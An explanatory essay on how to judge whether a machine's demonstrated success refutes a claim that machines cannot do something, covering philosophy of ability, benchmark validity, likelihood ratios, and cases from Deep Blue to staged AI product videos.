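# What counts as a demonstration that refutes a "machines cannot do X" claim

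## What the claim says and what an ability is

An impossibility claim about machines states that machines, or machines of some kind, cannot do a named thing, such as play good chess, use words properly or discover anything. A counterexample is a case of a machine doing that thing, offered as a refutation of the claim. Ada Lovelace made an early impossibility claim in 1843, when she wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". People still argue about whether machines originate anything. In such disputes, somebody usually presents a system that has apparently done the thing, and its supporters say the claim has been refuted. Critics answer that the system has only passed a proxy, a measurable task that stands in for the ability but can be passed without it. Judging between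 them requires facts about the system, an exact reading of the claim and some account of what it means to have an ability.

The mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in the paper that introduced what people now call the Turing test, listed claims he kept hearing about what machines cannot do. People granted that machines could do everything mentioned so far, then added that "you will never be able to make one to do X". Some examples of X were character traits, such as kindness, initiative, a sense of humour or a grasp of right and wrong. Others were feelings, such as falling in love or enjoying strawberries and cream, and others were intellectual feats, such as learning from experience, thinking about oneself and doing something "really new". Oddly, the list also included making mistakes.

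Turing found that people seldom gave any support for these claims, and he guessed that they were generalizing from the machines they had seen. A person sees thousands of machines in a lifetime, most of them ugly, fit for one narrow purpose and useless for a slightly different one, and concludes that all machines must be like that. Turing thought this was a poor induction from a small sample, like that of English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The claims may still be true even if the argument for them is bad. Turing also attributed many of the limits people had noticed to small memories. Until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits were very rare, and he thought the complaint that machines lack variety of behaviour was just a complaint that they lack storage.

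### Which machines, what kind of "cannot", and what X names

People who make impossibility claims often don't say which machines they mean, and the wider the class, the easier the claim is to refute. Any machine that does X refutes "no machine can do X". Only a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numerical weights) can refute "neural networks cannot do X", and if the network sent the hard step to a calculator, a critic can still object that the network didn't do X itself. A claim about today's machines covers only the time when it was made, so a success next year would refute only the forecast that listeners tend to read into it.

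Lovelace's remark can be read either way. The physicist Douglas Hartree, whom Turing quotes with approval, took it to be about the machines of her day, which did not seem to think for themselves. Turing then pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal digital computer. With enough storage and speed, and a suitable program, it could have mimicked any other digital machine, so if any digital machine can originate something, the Engine could have too.

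"Enough storage and speed" is a large condition, and it marks the difference between "cannot in principle" and "cannot in practice". A few claims of the in-principle kind are theorems. Turing had proved one himself, about digital computers with unlimited memory that answer yes-or-no questions. For each such machine, there is a question that it either answers wrongly or never answers. The question is whether a machine with a given description will ever answer "Yes" to anything. No demonstration can refute this theorem, not even a program that got a million such questions right, because the theorem implies only that each machine fails on some question. But that question can differ from machine to machine, and Turing noted that a second machine may well answer what the first could not. Nor had anybody proved that the human intellect is free of the same limits. The theorem therefore gives little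 support to the claim that machines cannot do something that people do.

Most people who claim that a machine cannot do something have no proof that it is impossible in principle. They usually mean that it would take more memory, data, time or money than anybody will have. One real success refutes both the practical claim and the claim of principle. Failures can weakly support the practical claim, but they are hardly evidence for the claim of principle. People also say more loosely that a machine "cannot" do something when nobody would bother to build one that could. Turing thought a machine might possibly be made to enjoy strawberries and cream, but that any attempt to do so would be idiotic.

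X may be an outcome or a way of reaching one. "Win at chess" is an outcome, and anybody who knows the rules can see whether it has happened. "Reason" and "understand" describe how a machine reaches its results, so two systems with identical results may differ in that respect. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said in a 1949 lecture that he would not agree that machine equals brain until a machine could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt", so a sonnet alone would not have satisfied him. Turing replied with an imaginary oral examination of a machine about its sonnet. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would not do as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the machine answers that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Teachers use such questions to find out whether a student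 understands something or has only memorized it, and Turing expected Jefferson to be impressed by a machine that could keep answering this way.

Turing may have been too hopeful. He had noticed himself that describing how a machine could do something on the list makes little impression, because people find the method, which has to be mechanical, "really rather base". Someone who thinks any mechanical method disqualifies the machine will accept no counterexample, so it saves trouble to find this out before running a test.

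Claims about outcomes often rest on claims about how those outcomes are produced. Suppose a critic in 1950 argued that no machine will win at chess, because winning takes thought and machines do not think. A machine's win shows that at least one of these premises is false, but not which one. In practice, people have found it much easier to give up the premise that chess takes thought than the premise that machines do not think.

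### When one instance is enough

If "no machine can do X" is a universal statement, a single machine that does X refutes it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the standard examples that one black swan refutes "all swans are white", whereas no number of failed searches refutes "unicorns exist". Likewise, someone who claims that some machine can do X needs only one case, and a thousand failed machines do not prove that none can.

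The philosopher Karl Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, put a condition on using a single counterexample to refute a theory. He wrote that "non-reproducible single occurrences are of no significance to science", and that scientists should treat a theory as falsified only when they discover a reproducible effect that refutes it. They refute the theory with a modest general statement describing the effect, which Popper called a falsifying hypothesis and which must itself have survived some tests. "The program solved the problem last Tuesday" reports only a single occurrence, whereas "This version of the program, with these settings, solves problems of this kind" is a falsifying hypothesis, because other people can test it by running the program. One true counterexample, such as a black swan, still contradicts a universal claim, but Popper's rule concerns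 when we have good enough reason to believe that there has been one.

Popper also listed the ways people save a theory from refutation. They add a hypothesis made up for the occasion, change a definition, doubt the experimenter's competence or honesty, or doubt the theoretician's acumen. All of these turn up in arguments about machines, and Popper did not forbid them all. He allowed an added hypothesis only if it made the theory more testable. The *Internet Encyclopedia* retells his example of an acceptable one: when Uranus strayed from the path predicted by Newton's laws, astronomers supposed that there was another planet, calculated its position, and found Neptune in 1846. A critic who says "the model had memorised the answer" meets Popper's rule if he adds that the model will fail on an unpublished question, but not if he says only that whatever the model did was not real reasoning and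 names no result that would change his mind. Popper also allowed a changed definition, but it makes a new theory, which has to be tested from the start. Someone who decides after the match that "good chess" requires understanding the game has conceded the old claim and made a new one, which may be true.

### One success and an ability

"Can" has more than one sense, even when applied to people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* uses an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, in which a golfer sinks a difficult putt. In one sense, he had the ability to sink it, which in Austin's words "follows merely from the premise that he does it". In another sense, the putt doesn't establish that he had the ability, because it could be a fluke, and ability seems to require some control and robustness.

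The legal philosopher Tony Honoré suggested that the golfer's success is enough for a specific ability but not for a general one, which would keep both intuitions. The encyclopedia reports this as a conjecture and explains the terms with a tennis player. She has the specific ability to serve when she is standing at the service line with ball and racquet. Because she has the training, she keeps the general ability even when she is miles from any court and has no racquet. Dependability is the part of the distinction that matters in disputes about machines, since a specific ability is being able to do a thing on one occasion and a general ability is being able to do it dependably across occasions. One authentic success refutes "no machine will ever once do X", if Honoré was right, but it does not refute "machines cannot be relied on to do X", which is the claim a hospital or a bank would want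 settled.

Philosophers disagree about the specific half of the conjecture. Boylan, in *Does Success Entail Ability?*, describes a bad darts player who always hits the board but has no say over where. Before he throws, he knows that the dart will land in the top half or the bottom half, but he would be wrong to say that he can hit the top, or that he can hit the bottom. If the board is divided into a million numbered regions, he is certain to hit one of them. If success entailed ability, there would be some particular region that he is able to hit on this throw, which would be an incredible boast. Boylan grants that after a lucky bullseye people feel forced to admit that the player "was able to" hit it, and tries to explain why that feels right even though success does not strictly entail ability. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, argues that success does entail ability,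 because people's judgements about how probable it is that someone is able to do something support that principle and count against the idea that ability requires control. *Ability and Possibility* takes a third position, that "able" is systematically ambiguous, with accidental success sufficient on one reading and something more required on the other.

The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because no one in it claims that one fluke establishes a dependable ability. The darts example applies to machines too. If a program prints a million candidate answers and one is right, that is a fluke like the darts player's, unless something in the program picks out the right answer.

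"Dependable" can mean more than one thing. Kikkert (2022), in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, separates local control from global availability. An agent has local control over an act when she would still have succeeded had things been very slightly different. An act is globally available to her when it is open to her across a wide variety of circumstances. An agent can have either without much of the other. A learner driver who parks well, and would have done so with the kerb a few centimetres further off, has local control, but she might have no chance on a hill or in the rain. Anyone can roll less than six with a fair die almost anywhere, and will succeed five times in six, but nobody exercises an ability in doing so because the result is due to chance.

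Kikkert argues that local control requires more than a high success rate, and the argument is relevant to any machine that works in many steps. Suppose a translator has a small chance of error on each sentence. If that were compatible with control, we would have to say that she exercised her ability on every sentence but translated the whole text correctly by luck, because the risks accumulate. If she has an independent 99% chance of getting each of 200 sentences right, her chance of a faultless text is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%. Kikkert therefore requires success in all of the very nearest scenarios.

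Some philosophers object that what matters is whether the success came from the ability, even if the person could easily have failed. In one example, the archer Artemis hits the only practice target that her brother Apollo has not bewitched. Any other target would have repelled the arrow, but her hit still came from skill. Kikkert replies that we should consider only scenarios at least as normal for the task as the actual one, and bewitched targets are not normal for archery. This seems right, and it helps in judging machines. If a program solves a word problem about apples, failing when the apples are changed to pears counts against it, but failing when half the digits are illegible does not.

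### What it is for a model to be able to do something

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin give an account of ability for machine learning systems. Their example is large language models, which are neural networks that continue text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They start from an old account of human ability, the conditional analysis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010, revised 2025) states it as the view that someone has the ability to do A if and only if she would do A if she tried. In Harding and Sharadin's version, a model can do X when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". They put the word in quotation marks because they do not credit the model with a will. An output counts as a try at X when the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at doing X.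 In full, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions, such as a way of wording the prompt and sampling the output, under which it reliably succeeds across the relevant questions whenever it "tries".

They want any such account to meet three requirements, and illustrate them with a man called Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries.

Reliability is the simplest requirement. If we hand Kevin one forged vase and he calls it a forgery, he may have guessed. The machine equivalent is UNIFORM, an imaginary model that ignores its input and picks every token at random from its vocabulary. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any output that a language model has ever produced. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, it would produce a given twenty-token answer about once in 10^94 tries. If a single success were enough to establish an ability, UNIFORM would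 be able to write anything. How often a model must succeed depends on the ability; for something harmful, such as producing hate speech, even one occurrence may matter.

An account of ability must also separate competence from performance. Performance is how well a system does on a test, and competence is the underlying capacity the test is meant to reveal. Kevin keeps his ability to judge vases when the lighting is poor or he is distracted, though he will make mistakes. Language models' performance is also very sensitive to test conditions. Harding and Sharadin point to work in which performance rose when researchers put worked examples in the prompt, had the model write out intermediate steps, or changed how the software cut the text into tokens, all without changing the model. A failure may therefore come from an auxiliary demand, which is something a test requires besides the ability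 it targets, such as careful counting or a very long output, so a failed test is weaker evidence for an impossibility claim than people usually assume.

The requirement of non-coincidence excludes successes that are reliable but still do not count. Kevin might get every vase right because he has seen them all before, with their labels. Or he might be sorting the vases by condition, in a collection where the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. Similarly, a user might tell a model to output 57 whatever he asks, and then ask for 23 + 34. The model prints 57, which is the correct sum, but nobody would take this as evidence that it can add, because it is only repeating the number it was given.

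Harding and Sharadin propose changing the input in two ways to tell whether a model is adding or repeating. The first is to change something that matters to the task, which should change the output. If the prompt changes from 23 + 34 to 24 + 34, a model that is adding will print 58, while one that is obediently repeating 57 will print 57 again. The second is to change something that doesn't matter, such as rewording the prompt as "the sum of 23 and 34", which should still give 57. This check catches a model that was following an instruction to print a random number between 50 and 60 and printed 57 by luck. An evaluator fixes the checks in advance, discards the outputs that fail them as not being attempts at X, and measures the success rate among the rest.

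One might suspect that this last step lets people discard every embarrassing failure as "not really trying". Harding and Sharadin partly answer this worry. An output can pass their checks and still be wrong, so honest failures still count. They also warn against claims about a model that tries on only a narrow range of questions. If 95 of 100 outputs are discarded, a perfect score on the other five is little evidence of ability. They concede, too, that their checks test only behaviour. If two abilities would produce the same outputs under all conditions, no change to the input can distinguish them, and one would have to look inside the model. Some philosophers think that real understanding and mere sensitivity to word statistics might be such a pair.

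On this account, relying on memory does not always disqualify someone. Kevin can do the job at an auction house that handles only vases he has seen before. He still lacks the ability to detect Ming forgeries in general, and whether that should matter to the auctioneer depends on which vases arrive next year.

### Construct validity

Kevin's examiners might choose the wrong vases. If they test him only on Yuan vases, his score is evidence about his skill with Ming vases only so far as the two kinds are alike. This is a problem of construct validity, which *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines as the degree to which a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them) provides evidence for claims about what the benchmark is supposed to measure. The term comes from psychology, where testers have long had to measure things, such as personality,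 that nobody can observe directly.

Bean and colleagues break a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering short word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer matches exactly. The task can fail to represent the phenomenon, since word problems may cover only part of mathematical reasoning. The metric can also fail, since an exact match gives no credit for a sound method with a slip at the end, and full credit for a lucky guess. The choice of items can mislead as well. When an examination forbids calculators, the examiners pick numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how a model will do with awkward numbers.

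To check, testers can ask whether the tasks cover all the important parts of the phenomenon (content validity), whether scores agree with those on other tests of the same thing and not with tests of different things (convergent and discriminant validity), and whether the test resembles the conditions in which people will use the system (ecological validity). Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 53.4% came with some evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. Where the developers defined what they were measuring, 47.8% of the definitions were contested. A dispute over whether a high score refutes "machines cannot reason" may therefore be a dispute over the meaning of "reason", which the test's developers may not have clearly defined.

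As a result, people read scores as abilities. The Oxford thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes researchers reporting that a model has general mathematical reasoning ability because it did well on a mathematics benchmark. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gives a case where this kind of inference looks doubtful. Models that had done very well on established tests of reasoning and language had notable difficulty with tasks in made-up languages. The paper attributes this to problems with the construct validity of at least some of the older benchmarks. It rejects the explanation that the made-up languages require some other ability, arguing that many of the things people call reasoning require abstraction that is sensitive to meaning. The older benchmarks may well be at fault, but the new tasks need the same scrutiny, because a low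 score on them could come from an auxiliary demand.

### The weight of a success

All this can go into one formula. For any success, and any rival explanation of it,

weight of the success = P(success, given the ability) ÷ P(success, given the rival explanation)

Statisticians call this a likelihood ratio. By Bayes's rule, the odds of the ability over the rival after the test equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

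Take a question whose answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and suppose that the rival explanation is memory: the model has no skill at such problems and repeats what it has seen. If the question and its answer leaked into the training data, a model with the skill might get it right 90% of the time and a model that merely remembers 95% of the time. The ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95. Such a success is worth nothing, however difficult the question. Now take a fresh question that nobody has published. The skilled model still succeeds 90% of the time, but the one that relies on memory has to guess, with a chance of 1 in 1,000. The ratio is 900. A sceptic who began at 20 to 1 against the skill moves to 45 to 1 in favour of it after one fresh success, and does not move at all after the leaked one. (The percentages are invented, but the contrast does not depend on them.)

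The ratio is always relative to one rival explanation, so the same result can be strong evidence against one rival and weak evidence against another. A fresh question rules out memory of that question, but the system may still be using a shortcut, a cue that yields right answers on a given test without the ability. Suppose a shortcut gives the right answer 80% of the time. Each success then has a weight of 0.90 ÷ 0.80, or 1.125, and ten successes in a row, if they are independent, have a combined weight of only about 3.2. Against blind guessing among four options, the same ten successes have a weight of more than 300,000. Adding more questions of the same kind makes up for a badly chosen test only slowly, so it is usually better to find a test on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Harding and Sharadin's changes to the input do this by making success improbable for a system that is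 doing something else.

Failures are also evidence. On the fresh question, the skilled model fails 10% of the time and the unskilled one 99.9% of the time, so a failure divides the odds that a model has the skill by about ten. If the answer must come at the end of an output so long that the software nearly always cuts it off, both models nearly always fail, and a failure is almost no evidence that the skill is missing.

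If a rival explanation implies the same behaviour as the ability in every possible test, the formula's ratio is always 1, so no choice of questions can distinguish the two. For example, philosophers have imagined a machine that looks up every answer in an enormous stored table. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish it from a machine that works the answers out, so the evidence has to come from how the machine is built.

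### Five rival explanations

The oldest rival explanation is staging, where the presenter arranges for the result to come from somewhere else. Turing took Jefferson's phrase "an easy contrivance" to cover devices such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet, with a switch to turn it on. A staged demonstration is almost certain to succeed however hard the task is, because the presenter chose the task. The chance of success drops sharply when a stranger chooses the next question on the spot, as the examiner does in Turing's oral examination.

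A presenter can also report one result honestly but leave out the rest. A guesser with a 1 in 1,000 chance on each try has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries. If the audience sees only the success, it favors ability over guessing by a factor of about 1.6, compared with 900 for a single try announced beforehand. So an audience needs to know how many attempts there were and who decided which to show.

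When a language model passes a test from memory, the usual reason is contamination, meaning that its training data contained the test questions, answers or close equivalents. Close equivalents are the difficult case. Harding and Sharadin admit that it is unclear how much one must reword a question to be sure that the model is no longer drawing on something it has memorised. Developers of commercial models also mostly keep their training data private, so outsiders can seldom check it.

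Shortcuts are harder to rule out than memory because they also work on new questions. If Kevin judges vases by their condition, he will correctly sort ones he has never seen, as long as the forgeries are the worn ones. Only a well-kept forgery or a worn but genuine Ming vase will expose him, and the examiner must first suspect the shortcut to think of trying one.

The last issue is help from people or tools. Turing expected his critics to attribute any surprise from a machine to "some creative mental act" of his own and give the machine no credit. In modern systems the question is often about the scaffold, the software around a model that splits up tasks, calls other programs, repeats attempts or checks outputs. Harding and Sharadin count only the core network as the model and treat the rest as background conditions, though they hold that a sufficiently elaborate scaffold in effect makes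 a new model. They regard the boundary as largely a matter of convention, and for an impossibility claim the wording of the claim sets it. A language model with a calculator attached is a machine, so anything the pair can do counts against the claim that no machine can do it. If the claim is about language models, only the model's contribution counts.

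## Public demonstrations and matches

A public demonstration shows, at most, that a machine did something once under the conditions the audience could see. The audience usually doesn't learn how many failures came before, or whether somebody out of sight was helping. Chess shows how much this matters, because people argued for forty years over what a machine's win would prove.

### Dreyfus and Mac Hack

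In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the RAND Corporation, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared this forecast with existing programs. One, by Simon and two colleagues, had lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. The latest, from MIT, played "a stupid game". "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess," Dreyfus wrote, two years before Simon's deadline.

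In 1967 Dreyfus lost a chess game to Mac Hack, a new program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Computer scientists spread the news with some glee, and Alvin Toffler retold the story in *Future Shock* as though Dreyfus had said that no computer would ever play even amateur chess. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) called this a distortion and said he had only reported, correctly, the state of the art in 1965.

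The word "still" supports Dreyfus, since it limits the sentence to the programs of 1965. But the paper as a whole did argue that digital computers have limits. Its summary lists three human ways of handling information that digital computers lack, and says that machines will make no significant progress on two of four types of intelligent activity until somebody builds an entirely different sort of computer. In the 1972 book, Dreyfus also wrote that Mac Hack seemed to have stopped improving, as one would expect given the limitations of digital computers. His critics therefore had a real impossibility claim to attack, but they attacked the wrong sentence, using a game that hardly bore on the larger claim.

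The game was also weak evidence of how well Mac Hack played. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, and the chess coach who went through the moves in *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) considered him a beginner. Simon and his colleagues had said in the 1950s that a program could beat a beginner, so a second case added little. Mac Hack's tournament games, against opponents who had no part in the dispute, are better evidence. It won a few, though by Dreyfus's account it lost every tournament game in the two years before his book. He rated the best computer of 1972 "class C amateur" at most. That is a low grade but still an amateur one, so by his own reckoning the sentence from 1965 was out of date.

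### Deep Blue and Kasparov

The chess victory that Simon had predicted within ten years took about forty. IBM's chess machine, Deep Blue, lost a six-game match to the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1996. An improved version, which examined about 200 million positions a second, beat him in a rematch in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue the second, the next three were draws, and Kasparov resigned the last after 19 moves. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, no computer had previously beaten a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls.

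Kasparov's suspicions began with the second game. He had offered pawns as bait, since programs of the time nearly always took material when they could. Deep Blue declined them and closed off his counterplay. Kasparov then resigned a position that chess fans on the internet soon worked out he could have drawn. After the third game, he suggested in public that human players might have been making the machine's moves. He said he knew how computers played and could not see how one of them could find a move that only the world's best players would find and then overlook an easy draw.

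Two computer scientists, Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, thought the explanation was obvious to anyone who wrote chess programs. Deep Blue had spent about 15 minutes on the decision instead of its usual three. It first preferred a queen move that won material, then found as it searched deeper that this gave Kasparov too much in return, and changed its choice. All of that lay within the number of moves it could look ahead. The drawing line lay slightly beyond it. (Kasparov had missed the draw as well, they pointed out, so it can't have been so easy.)

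Kasparov asked for printouts of the machine's calculations, and IBM refused to hand them over during the match. IBM had a fair reason, as McDermott (1997) argued in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, comparing the request to bugging the hotel room where Kasparov discussed strategy with his assistants. Accounts differ on when he received the printouts. Hoekenga (2007), in *Mind over Machine*, writes that he got them the day after the match, but Kasparov wrote in *Time* two weeks later that he still did not have the complete set. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* says that IBM released the detailed logs only after it had taken the machine out of service. These accounts are compatible if the first batch was incomplete. IBM maintained that people had intervened only between games, to fix bugs, as the rules allowed. It also turned down a rematch and dismantled the machine,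 so nobody could set up the position again to see whether Deep Blue would repeat its move.

Logs kept by the accused party could not have settled the matter anyway. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) offered better evidence when it returned to the position and reported that three leading chess programs all chose the move Deep Blue had played. Kasparov's suspicion rested on the premise that no machine would play that way, and this result showed that the premise was false, though it doesn't prove that nobody helped Deep Blue in 1997. In his 2017 book *Deep Thinking*, reviewed in *Kasparov Thinks Deeply about His Battle with a Machine* (Schaeffer, 2017), Kasparov wrote that he used to answer "I don't know" when people asked whether Deep Blue had cheated, and that after twenty years his answer was "no".

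Apart from the charge of cheating, almost nobody disputed the result. The rules of chess were centuries old and IBM could not adjust them to suit its machine. Every move was public, so anyone with a board could check that it was legal and that the final position was lost. Kasparov also tested the machine as a hostile examiner would. He had beaten the earlier version, had studied how such machines go wrong, and steered for slow, closed positions, which they had a reputation for playing badly. Because he chose half the moves, IBM could not select the problems its machine faced, as a company can when it films a demonstration.

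Faking the match would also have been difficult. In the chess automaton hoaxes of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, a strong player hidden in the cabinet could beat most visitors, but in 1997 no human player was stronger than Kasparov. A grandmaster overruling the machine at one or two critical moments might still have made a difference, so Kasparov's question about human intervention was reasonable. IBM left it open by being both his opponent and the sponsor who paid the officials.

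Deep Blue's win refuted the claim that no machine could beat the world champion in a match, but it did not settle who was the better player. Schaeffer and Plaat thought Deep Blue was not, at least not yet. They believed Kasparov had played better chess and wasted his chances, and they noted that the machine had yet to face the other top grandmasters. Six games is also a small sample. If two equal players draw half their games, each has about a 39% chance of winning a six-game match. Later machines settled the question of whether computers could be better, and by 2014 an ordinary chess program on a smartphone could outplay Deep Blue.

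### The same result and the word "thinking"

Before the match, quite a few people believed that a machine would need general intelligence to win. After beating a predecessor of Deep Blue in 1989, Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books and write the best plays, and that this was impossible. Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that in 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program made only for chess would ever beat everyone. Hofstadter thought a program that could do so would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

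Deep Blue could not discuss poetry or, as McDermott noted, even recognise a chess piece. This left two ways to revise the old belief, and Hofstadter had already chosen one in 1996, when Deep Blue won a single game. The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows* quotes him: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He said that one can get round deep thinking in chess the way one can fly without flapping one's wings. McDermott used the same comparison the following year to argue the opposite. Airplanes fly even though their wings stay still, and in his view Deep Blue's unusual method was no better reason to deny that it thought about chess.

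Commentators agreed about what Deep Blue did but disagreed about whether to call it thinking, so another match could not have settled the dispute. Simon was willing to call it thinking because the machine discarded useless lines instead of searching every one. The philosopher John Searle said that one could say the same of a pocket calculator, and that human intelligence requires consciousness, which meant that no chess result could have satisfied him. The strongest argument in the dispute seems to be McDermott's answer to those who dismissed the machine's search as "blind". He argued that any explanation of intelligence has to build it from smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent, so the steps of a truly intelligent computer would look just as blind. This removes an objection but gives no positive reason to think that Deep Blue understood chess, and McDermott himself called it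 no more than "a little bit" intelligent.

Spectators are poor judges of what these matches show. One of Deep Blue's designers later said that a bug in the first game made it play a random move, which Kasparov took for deep strategy. Language models can now talk at length about books and history, which bears on Kasparov's 1989 remark, but they came from research on text and drew little from chess machines.

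### Demonstrations that failed inspection

Most demonstrations have no opponent. The maker picks the task, runs it in private and publishes a recording or a description. An outsider then has to find out how the maker got the result.

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving through streets and along a highway and then parking. An opening caption said that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons and that the car was driving itself. Ashok Elluswamy, who directed Tesla's driver-assistance software, testified about the video in 2022 in a lawsuit over a fatal crash, and Reuters reported his testimony in January 2023. He said the car had followed a route that Tesla had mapped in three dimensions beforehand, which customers' cars could not do. Drivers had taken control during test runs, and one car had hit a fence in Tesla's car park while trying to park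 itself. He defended the video by saying it was meant to portray what Tesla could build into the system, not what customers could buy in 2016. But the caption had made a claim about the car in the video, so with this defence he gave up what the video seemed to prove. Cars with nobody at the wheel have since carried paying passengers in several American cities, so the video's forecast was reasonable, even though the video was bad evidence for it.

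Google's video of December 2023 introduced Gemini, a model that takes in images as well as text. A person drew a duck, moved cups around and made hand gestures, and Gemini seemed to watch and comment aloud as it happened. When Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg, asked how the video was made, Google told her that its staff had given the model still frames from the footage and typed their prompts. In the video, for example, Gemini appears to recognise a game of rock, paper, scissors from the moving hand. According to a post Google had published about making the video, the model received three still pictures together and a hint that it was looking at a game. In a note under the video, Google said that it had shortened the delays and the answers, but did not mention the stills or the typed prompts. Oriol Vinyals, a research leader at Google, replied that all the prompts and outputs were real,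 though shortened, and that the video illustrated what such an experience could look like. His reply supports the claim that Gemini could identify the game from three pictures and a hint, but not that it could follow live video, which Google's products came to do later.

In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes programming software, announced that hundreds of AI agents had written a web browser from scratch in about a week, producing more than a million lines of code. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said that the browser "kind of" worked. Outside programmers who tried to build it from Cursor's published code found that the code would not compile into a working program. They also found that the browser relied on existing open-source components for jobs such as reading web pages' code, which weakened the claim that it was written "from scratch". Wilson Lin, the engineer who ran the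 project, published fixes and instructions that let outsiders run the browser and display simple pages, with visible faults. Lin described the project as a research experiment in running many agents together and said the browser was never meant to compete with ordinary ones.

Critics could settle most of Cursor's case within days, unlike the other two. Tesla's video was five years old when former employees told *The New York Times* in December 2021 about the mapped route and a crash during filming, and Elluswamy's testimony confirmed their account only the next year. Publishing the code exposed Cursor to embarrassment, but the code then showed that a modest version of the claim was true. The number of lines was never good evidence, since it is easy to produce a million lines that do not compile.

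### The robot hand and its headline

A demonstration can leave a false impression even when its maker publishes everything that matters. In October 2019 OpenAI showed a robot hand turning a Rubik's Cube until it was solved, using a neural network trained in simulation. OpenAI reported in the announcement that the hand succeeded 60% of the time on simpler scrambles, which take 15 turns to undo, and 20% on the hardest ones, which take 26. It usually failed by dropping the cube.

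The psychologist Gary Marcus objected to the headline, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*. A reader would suppose that the network had learned to solve the puzzle, he argued, when a conventional algorithm had worked out which faces to turn and the network had learned only to turn them. He thought "manipulating" would have been more accurate. He also complained that the low success rate and the sensors inside the cube were easy to miss. OpenAI could answer that its announcement had named the algorithm and said that the research was about perception and dexterity, because those were the hard parts for machines. Both sides had the facts right. Software had been solving the puzzle for decades, and purpose-built machines could do it in under a second, so the only new thing was the handling, and the headline named the part that was old. (How to divide credit between a model and the software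 around it is a question for a later section.)

The percentages are also uncertain because they came from ten trials on the real hand. Two successes in ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate from about 3% to 56%. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021.

### The arithmetic of selection

A film of the hand solving one of the hardest scrambles would look the same whether the hand succeeded one time in five or every time. How strong the film is as evidence depends on how many attempts its maker could choose from.

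Suppose that a system succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. It fails once with probability 1 − p, and fails n times in a row with probability (1 − p) to the power of n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a system succeeds in 1% of attempts, the chance that it fails all of 300 attempts is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. Its maker therefore has about a 95% chance of filming at least one success. The robot hand, with a success rate of 20%, needs only 14 attempts to reach the same 95%.

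Showing an audience only the best of many attempts lowers the likelihood ratio described in the last section. A success in a single attempt announced beforehand is 99 times as likely from a system that succeeds 99% of the time as from one that succeeds 1% of the time. If each system makes 300 attempts and the audience sees only the best, a success is about 1.05 times as likely from the better system.

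This can happen without anyone lying. The 300 attempts could come from 300 teams that each try once, with only the team that gets lucky announcing its result. They could also be attempts at 300 different tasks, from which the maker picks the one that went well. Real attempts are seldom fully independent, because a system that fails once on a task often fails the same way again, so extra attempts help less than the formula implies. Without knowing the number of attempts, the audience cannot correct for this selection even roughly.

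Showing only selected attempts does less to weaken a claim that a machine can do a specific task, since a genuine success on the three-hundredth try is still a success. A buyer, however, wants to know the chance that all of k attempts succeed, which researchers write as pass^k. A highlight reel can't show this because it leaves out the failures.

### What a demonstration must disclose

The maker should first report the number of attempts, including those on tasks it later dropped, and its rule for deciding when to stop. The rule matters because a maker who stops at the first success can always truthfully report that the last attempt worked. If there were few attempts, the raw count is less misleading than a percentage.

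In Google's case, the important edits were changes to the input and the timing rather than cuts, so a viewer needs the exact prompts, images and files given to the system, and preferably an unbroken recording at normal speed. With software, the maker can publish the version that produced the result, with instructions for running it.

An account of human control should record who could act, when, and what they did. It must cover preparation, such as Tesla's mapping of the route, and the time between attempts, such as the breaks between games when IBM's engineers could change Deep Blue's program. Such help does not necessarily disqualify a result. Tesla could have claimed that a car could drive a mapped route with a driver ready to take over, and its test runs would have supported something close to that.

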